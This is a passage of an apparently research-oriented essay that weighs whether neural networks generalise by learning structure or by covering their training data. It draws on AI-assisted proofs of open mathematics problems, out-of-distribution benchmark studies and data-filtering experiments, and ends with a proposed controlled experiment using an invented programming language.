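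Erdős's construction keeps the number system fixed and uses more and more primes. The new one keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. If f measures the size of the system, the arrangement has at most A^f points, and each has on average at least B^f partners, where A and B are constants greater than 1. Since

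B^f = (A^f)^(log B / log A)

the number of partners is at least a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős had thought impossible.

Most of the steps have clear predecessors.

| Step in the proof | Nearest earlier work |
|---|---|
| Treat the points as numbers and look for differences of length 1 | Erdős's grid |
| Get many such differences from primes that split | An argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh about number systems |
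| Find an endless series of larger systems that stay manageable | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Make chosen primes split in every system in the series | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| Use larger and larger systems to place points in a plane | Similar constructions in coding theory and sphere packing, but none for this problem |

The last step was the new one, and Sawin explains why people missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and let the set of points grow. Every choice of system gives Erdős's result again, so people had no reason to expect that a series of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea "very scary" because it often fails and is hard to think through.

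Few others had looked for a counterexample, because nearly everyone believed Erdős was right. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group of suitable experts would have found one if they had spent about as long on the problem as they later spent studying the model's proof. If so, the model's advantage was partly that it pursued an approach people had thought unpromising.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point (x, y, z) to a new point, using one polynomial for each new coordinate. (The coordinates can be complex numbers.) The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible near any given point, because no two points close enough to that point land in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture held that the map must then be reversible as a whole. This is easy to prove with one variable, since the map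 has to be a straight line. For more variables, Aragon's *One Tiny Map* describes 87 years of partial results and failed proofs.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables. As Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report, he credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, and the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. If we write t for 1 + xy, the new coordinates are:

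- t³z + y²t(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xt²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map would be reversible if the conjecture were true. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The map is easy to check, but Terence Tao (2026) argues in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. The map's three polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18. That allows for about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel, but the polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

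Mathematicians later found a simpler way to describe the map. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. We can usually split a cubic back into such a pair in three ways, because any of its three roots can be the root of the linear factor. Once we fix the scale of the factors, multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if we already know roughly where the linear factor's root is, we can still tell it apart from the other two after a small change to the cubic. So the map is reversible locally but not as a whole.

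These ingredients were already known. Surprisingly, a particular three-dimensional slice of the pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space, so three freely chosen coordinates can describe it. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this. In hindsight, the slice's structure was the new step, but Fable may have reached the map by another route.

In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. The counterexample was therefore probably not in that model's training data, though Cook may have used a different version of Claude from the one that helped to find it.

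### How much was search?

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By early December, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. In November, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them all.

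The models' successes don't seem to come mostly from trying a huge number of ideas and occasionally getting lucky. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Tim Gowers recalls first thinking that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and being relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things, without deep insight. If luck of this kind explained most of the successes, counterexamples should be unusually common among them. But djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

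The number of failed attempts matters too. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000. An average result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computation. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt.

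Gowers suggests a way to judge how much such a success rate can explain. He measures the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. A hint of k bits answers k yes-or-no questions, so an expert without it could try all 2^k possibilities. If the model had a one in eleven chance on each problem, eleven attempts could replace a hint of only about 3.5 bits, since 2^3.5 is about 11. The hint "look for a counterexample" would take at least one of those bits, and more when everyone expects a proof. Repeated attempts alone would therefore not supply much of a difficult proof.

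In reality, the problems surely differed in difficulty, and some were easier than people had thought. Daniel Litt, another of Alon's co-authors, notes that AI has had its best results when it has tried whole lists of problems and solved some of them. The success rate then depends on both the model's skill and which problems were on the list. Running a model many times on one problem would separate the two, and OpenAI has done this for the unit distance problem with varying amounts of computation. Choosing the questions in advance also helps. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions right in June.

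An automatic checker can also reject bad proofs before anyone publishes them. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). So the model could usually write a publishable proof without Lean's help, although OpenAI may have discarded faulty papers in other ways.

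The model also searched within each attempt. Arul Shankar read its reasoning on the unit distance problem and describes it trying ideas from many parts of mathematics, moving on quickly from most of them and then working methodically once it reached the right one. The model itself chose which ideas to pursue in this search.

### Old methods in new combinations

A defender of the coverage account can argue that these proofs recombine methods from the training data. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, similarly says that the model behind the unit distance proof "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

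The proofs can also look more original than they are. Another OpenAI proof shows that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The physicists Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) checked it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They accepted the result but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it rests on. Wood makes a similar complaint about the unit distance paper. Readers who rely on the citations will therefore underestimate how much the proofs draw on earlier work.

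The structure account also predicts recombination, because transfer means using old methods on new problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. It was in the training data, but the model had to identify it as useful for both problems.

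Choosing the right methods is difficult because there are so many combinations. A mathematician who knows 1,000 methods can pick three in about 166 million ways, and most of these combinations are useless for any given problem. The methods also need adapting to fit together. For example, Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one number of the right kind, while the unit distance proof needs a rapidly growing supply of them.

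Networks' failure to recombine SCAN's commands counted as evidence for the coverage account, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss successful recombination now. But a model trained on the mathematical literature has learned from a vast number of worked combinations, and smaller networks needed many examples before they could handle new combinations.

We can measure how far a proof goes beyond the literature by tracing each step to its nearest published source, as in the table for the unit distance proof. Formal proofs help with part of this because they must list every result they assume without proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance proof that assumes only two earlier results, one by Golod and Shafarevich and one by Shafarevich alone. The proof also uses an idea from Ellenberg and Venkatesh, but the Lean version doesn't show this because the proof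 doesn't rely on their theorem, so experts still have to trace ideas by hand.

They would also need to trace human proofs in the same way. Sauer mentions the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. If human proofs are just as close to earlier work, closeness can't show that a model lacks an ability that mathematicians have. Gowers's hints are another way to compare proofs by models and people. He guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short hint, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would need a much longer one, because it involved several surprising ideas.

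### Work that a program can't check

Mathematics may also be a favourable case because a program can check the answers. Developers can give a model huge numbers of problems during training and reward it automatically for correct solutions. On the coverage account, models should do much worse in fields where this kind of training isn't possible.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports similar weaknesses found by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations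 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This second result is more informative than the first because the task's difficulty alone can't explain the gap between models and people.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at some tasks and still be improving at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to them. That transfer, if it happens, would favour the structure account. But developers can also train models directly on open-ended tasks, for example by having people rate the answers, so progress on those tasks could come from practice.

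Researchers could train a model further on checkable problems alone and measure whether its open-ended work improves. Both kinds of task could come from mathematics, to keep the subject the same. A program can check the proof of a stated conjecture, but not whether a new conjecture or definition is worth studying. Mathematicians could judge that without knowing whether a person or a model had suggested it. If the extra training made the model better at proofs but not at choosing what to prove, its new skill would be narrower than the structure account predicts.

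## What the tests share, where they differ, and what a decisive one needs

Some of the experiments favour the structure account and others the coverage account, but they differ a good deal in what they controlled for.

| Experiments | Evidence that the test lay outside the training data | Compared with | Did anyone look inside the network? | Result | Account favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers on changed images | Researchers removed similar pictures, then whole styles, from a public training set | Models trained without the removal; people | Seldom | Losing near-copies did little harm, but losing all drawings did a lot | Structure within a style, coverage across styles |
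| New combinations of known commands | Researchers built the training sets themselves | Other splits of the data; people in one case | Sometimes | Failure with little variety in training, success with a lot | Mixed |
| Orbits, routes and sums | Researchers knew the data, but many test cases were in distribution | Simple models with the true state; networks trained from scratch | Yes | Networks held useful rules and maps but often failed to use them on new tasks | Structure for the simplest tasks, otherwise unclear |
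| Fine-tuning | Researchers knew the fine-tuning data but seldom the pretraining data | The same model before fine-tuning; models trained from scratch | Sometimes | Traits spread widely, but facts did not reverse | Coverage for facts, unclear for traits |
| Altered maths problems and unfamiliar programming languages | The material was rare, but nobody showed that it was absent | Familiar versions of the same problems | No | Low scores without tools, and nearly 100% for the best model with them | Unclear |
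| ARC puzzles | The organisers kept the test puzzles secret | People | Only through the models' written reasoning | Scores rose from near 0% to near 100% | Slightly structure, though practice could explain it |
| Models trained on old text | The text came from before a cutoff date, apart from some leaks | A modern twin | No | A few very simple programs, far fewer than the twin wrote | Mostly coverage |
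| Proofs of open problems | Nobody had published a solution | Earlier human work | Only through the models' written reasoning | Known methods in new combinations solved famous problems | Moderately structure |

With few exceptions, the experiments with fully known training data used small networks, and those with the strongest models tested networks trained on data that outsiders can't examine. So when a leading model succeeds where a small one fails, the reason may be that larger networks are better at learning general rules, or that the leading model trained on more of the relevant cases. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary the network's size and the contents of its training data independently.

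### Searching the training data

The experimenter needs a training set they can search, because otherwise contamination can be mistaken for generalisation. Even a little contamination matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through its English training documents.

They also measured how much a filter's thoroughness matters. They removed medical content from a set of web pages in two ways, by deleting whole documents and by deleting individual medical tokens, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered data needed only about a thirtieth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with whole documents removed, and less than a seven-thousandth to match the one trained with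 individual tokens removed. The document filter had evidently left in a lot of useful medical text.

Researchers also need to know what related material remains in the training data. Abhinav Patil and colleagues removed every sentence containing a chosen grammatical construction from Wikipedia text, and small language models trained on the rest still learned the construction fairly well. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) concludes from experiments of this kind that memorisation alone can't explain the models' success.

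In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences that help models learn a construction, besides direct examples of it. One of their 15 constructions appears in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", where "themselves" has to agree with "adults", although "Victoria" is closer. A much simpler training sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", gives indirect evidence for the same rule.

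Dai and colleagues estimated how much each training sentence influenced a model's preference for the grammatical version. For each construction, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that were not direct examples of it, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The influential sentences had more of the construction's structure than the random ones in all 11 constructions where they could measure this.

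These models learned something from simple sentences that helped with more complicated ones, which favours the structure account. But the direct examples were still in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that indirect evidence would have been enough without them. Miyu Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training data and got a result less favourable to that account. As *Under the Influence* (2026) describes it, models learned from direct examples, such as an invented word followed by "loves herself", but did not generalise from indirect ones.

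### Measuring distance

A network's rule may hold only up to some distance from the training data, so the experimenter needs test cases at several distances. They also need a way to measure distance that doesn't depend on whether the network succeeds.

*At the Edge of Understanding* proposes measuring how unfamiliar an input is from the network's internal activity. The method uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which learns to describe that activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. If an input is unfamiliar, the description should need more features, or rarer ones, or fit less well. The researchers combine these signs into one score:

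F = (squared error of the description)/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active in training. With natural logarithms, a feature active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one active 20% of the time a weight of 1.4.

In the small model trained on children's stories without typos, the number of active features rose almost linearly as the researchers added typos, and was nearly 30% higher when every word contained one. The average score rose from 527.9 for clean text to 568.7 when half the words had typos.

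However, adding typos to questions also increased the number of active features in Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on ordinary web text that must have contained many typos. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when only 5% of the words had typos. So extra active features can be a sign that the network handles an input badly, even when its training data included similar inputs.

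The opposite problem is more serious for a test of the two accounts. If a network has learned a general rule, it may represent a new case much as it represents familiar ones. The internal score would then be low, and the experimenter would mistake success on a new case for success on a familiar one. It is better to measure distance from the training data directly, for example by shared wording and intermediate steps, and to report the internal score separately. If the network had learned a rule, we would expect a new case to be far away by the first measure and close by the second.

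Experimenters also need to choose their measure of unfamiliarity before seeing the results. On text with typos, the internal score had almost no correlation with two standard measures, so an experimenter who tried all three could pick whichever gave the answer they preferred.

### Baselines for the model and the task

A matched baseline is a model that differs from the test model only in the training data under study. Without one, a failure may only mean that the model is too small or its data too noisy. The model talkie and its modern twin are a partial match, because scanning errors affect only talkie. Dai and colleagues came closer by giving each retrained model the same starting weights and data order as the original.

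People's scores on the same items help to show whether a test is hard or misleading for reasons unrelated to the training data. Comparing a network's score with that of a simple rule guards against the opposite mistake of taking an easy success for a learned skill. In the experiment with linked magnets, for instance, a program that always answered "no link" would have beaten one of the networks.

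Simple rules can also reveal how a network gets its answers. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. One shortcut is to choose a phrase near words that also appear in the question. For each of five shortcuts, the researchers split the questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. The more a model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second, the more the model relied on the shortcut.

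### Using several shifts

Štefánik and colleagues used this to check the common assumption that models with high OOD scores rely less on shortcuts. All their models had been trained on the SQuAD dataset. They ranked the models by how little they relied on shortcuts, and again by their scores on each of five OOD test sets. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

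Scores on SQuAD's own test questions gave τ = 0.70, which means agreement on about 85% of pairs. Three of the OOD sets did slightly better. The other two did much worse, with τ = 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Agreement for NaturalQuestions was about 55% of pairs, little better than chance. Choosing the top model on NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best model did.

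One reason is that different datasets can share the same shortcuts. The accuracy of a model trained on SearchQA fell by an average of 16.2% when the shortcuts didn't work, compared with 3.2% for a model trained on SQuAD. A model can therefore learn a shortcut from one dataset and use it to get a good OOD score on another. But this can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA also encouraged shortcuts in training, yet it was the best test set for exposing them. The study covers only known shortcuts and one kind of task.

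Success on one OOD test also doesn't guarantee success on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 128 examples from one dataset. They then tested each model on seven other datasets. OPT 30B, a model from 2022, scored 86.0% on one of them and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%.

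Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether a model does better than expected on one test when it does better than expected on another. They tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and subtracted the score that its in-distribution accuracy predicted, much as in calculating effective robustness. They then correlated the remainders between test sets. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, the correlation between the test sets MNLI and RTE was 0.64 in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo2 and −0.57 in the 32-billion-weight version. There was no consistent pattern across models, though a newer model, SmolLM 3B, had more consistently positive correlations than an OPT model of similar size.

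Some of the variation could be noise, since several models scored close to chance on some test sets. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had trained on the test items. Even so, the gap between 86.0% and 49.7% is large enough to show that a single test set is inadequate.

The average over one test set can also hide opposite trends. Suppose a new model is 10 points more accurate than an old one on 60% of the images and 5 points less accurate on the rest. Its average accuracy rises by 4 points, even though it is worse on 40% of the images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used OOD tests and found groups, sometimes more than half of a test set, in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. A search like this will find some groups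 by chance, but these groups were coherent in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The straight-line relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on changed images may therefore have hidden some reliance on shortcuts.

### Inspecting the mechanism

Even several tests can't show how a network reached its answers. The network that moved whole rows and columns of a picture got every answer right on one task, but its method hardly helped when objects had to turn. The taxi network made many mistakes despite having an accurate map. Scores alone would have been misleading about both networks. The experimenter should therefore look for the rule inside the network, change the relevant activity and check that the answers change as the rule implies.

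### How much a result should change our minds

A pass is strong evidence for the structure account only if the coverage account made it unlikely. Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × P(pass if the structure account is right) / P(pass if the coverage account is right)

The probabilities below are invented. Test A uses secret puzzles of a kind developers can practise for. Test B covers a subject that the experimenter has removed from the training data.

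| Test | Chance of a pass on the structure account | Chance of a pass on the coverage account | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.42 |

Someone who starts out undecided should put the probability of the structure account at about 53% after a pass on test A and at 92% after a pass on test B. If tests like A were independent, 19 passes on them would have the same effect as one pass on B. But they wouldn't be independent, because the same practice could help with all of them.

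Test B is more informative even though the network is less likely to pass it. But a pass would be stronger evidence for the structure account than a failure would be against it, since a network that learns general rules might still fail because the test is too hard.

Even a small chance of a leak can make a good test much less informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the subject of test B leaked into the training data, and that if it did, a network would pass 90% of the time on either account. The chance of a pass becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 on the structure account and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22 on the coverage account. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the structure account by 3, compared with 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 if a leak were ruled out.

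Both sides also need to state their probabilities before the test, or the circularity objection applies. After a pass, a defender of the coverage account could decide that the case had been similar to the training data after all, and raise their probability of a pass from 0.05 to 0.5. The pass would then multiply the odds by only 1.2.

### Experiments that come close

The experiment with drawings already meets several of these requirements. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images and another on 57 million pictures of all kinds. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which mixed photographs with drawings.

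| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on drawings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Pictures of all kinds | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition test sets, the first model reached only about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on the same number of mixed pictures, whether the training sets had 4 million pictures or 57 million. It did slightly better than the mixed model on natural images, so its low score on renditions was not due to a general weakness. As the coverage account predicts, more photographs did not make up for the missing drawings. But models that had trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy, so they had learned something from the photographs that was useful for drawings.

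Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the network the same size, so their experiment can't show whether a larger one would have generalised better. Rathi and Radford did vary the size, and found that larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on medical text. The coverage account predicts this, but medicine is a poor subject for a test because much of it consists of separate facts, such as which drug treats which disease, that no rule learned from other text would supply.

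### A proposed experiment

A better subject would have rules that fit in a short manual, so a capable learner could work out the answers. Programming is a good candidate. The experimenter would invent a small programming language with a notation absent from the training data, write a manual for it, and set several hundred short problems with automatic tests.

The next step is to prepare four training sets of equal size that share most of their text but differ in the code they contain. Ordinary prose would replace any code removed.

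| Training set | Code it contains | Distance of the test from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many programs in the invented language, plus other languages | None |
| 2 | Other languages of similar design | Small |
| 3 | Only languages of very different design | Large |
| 4 | No code, but mathematics and written instructions such as recipes | Largest |

The experimenter would train models of three sizes on each set, three times each with different starting weights, which makes 36 models. Each would then get the manual with 0, 1, 10 or 100 solved examples. Every model gets the same problems, so differences in score can't come from differences in difficulty, as they can when comparing Python with Brainfuck.

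Models trained on set 1 are the matched baseline. If they can't solve the problems, either the models are too small or the problems are too hard. People who have never programmed would get the same manual and examples. The simple-rule comparison would be a program that copies the closest example and changes one symbol, because talkie may have solved its cipher problem in roughly this way. The experimenter would also ask each model what very short programs do, to check whether it understood the manual.

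If the training set is searchable, the experimenter can check it for leaked test problems and for other problems that share steps with them. In the models that succeed, the experimenter could also change the internal record of a variable's value and see whether the model's prediction of the program's output changes to match.

Before training begins, defenders of each account would state what they expect. They might give predictions like these for the largest models with ten examples, as a share of the score of models trained on set 1. (The numbers are again invented.)

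| Training set | Structure account | Coverage account |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 90% | 50% to 90% |
| 3 | Above 70% | Below 30% |
| 4 | Above 40% | No better than the copying program |

The structure account also implies that the gap between sets 1 and 4 should narrow as models grow, whereas the coverage account implies that it should stay the same or widen, as it did for medicine.

If large models trained on set 4 solved many of the problems after a few examples and clearly beat the copying program, that would count heavily against the coverage account. A defender of that account could reply that recipes resemble programs, but only by abandoning the measure of similarity agreed in advance. To find out what the models had relied on, the experimenter could use Dai and colleagues' method to find the most influential training text, remove it and retrain.

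The structure account would be hard to defend if scores on sets 3 and 4 stayed near those of the copying program at every size, even though the models understood the manual and people did well. It would be even harder to defend if 100 examples hardly helped. The models would then have had all the information they needed, so a defender couldn't say the rule was impossible to learn.

Several results would not rule out either account. If the models misunderstood the manual, or if people also failed, the test would have been too hard to provide much evidence about transfer. Success on set 2 and failure on sets 3 and 4 would also be ambiguous, because languages of similar design share both rules and surface patterns. If scores stayed high on set 3 but collapsed on set 4, neither account would be right in its simple form. That result would fit Freeborn's view that networks learn rules that work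 only within limits, and repeating the experiment with training sets between 3 and 4 would help locate the limit.

The experiment would take a lot of computation, because models have to be fairly large to program well. Training data is usually increased in proportion to model size, so a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computation to train. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment in at least one very different subject, since Boglioni and colleagues' results suggest that a model could pass in programming and fail elsewhere.
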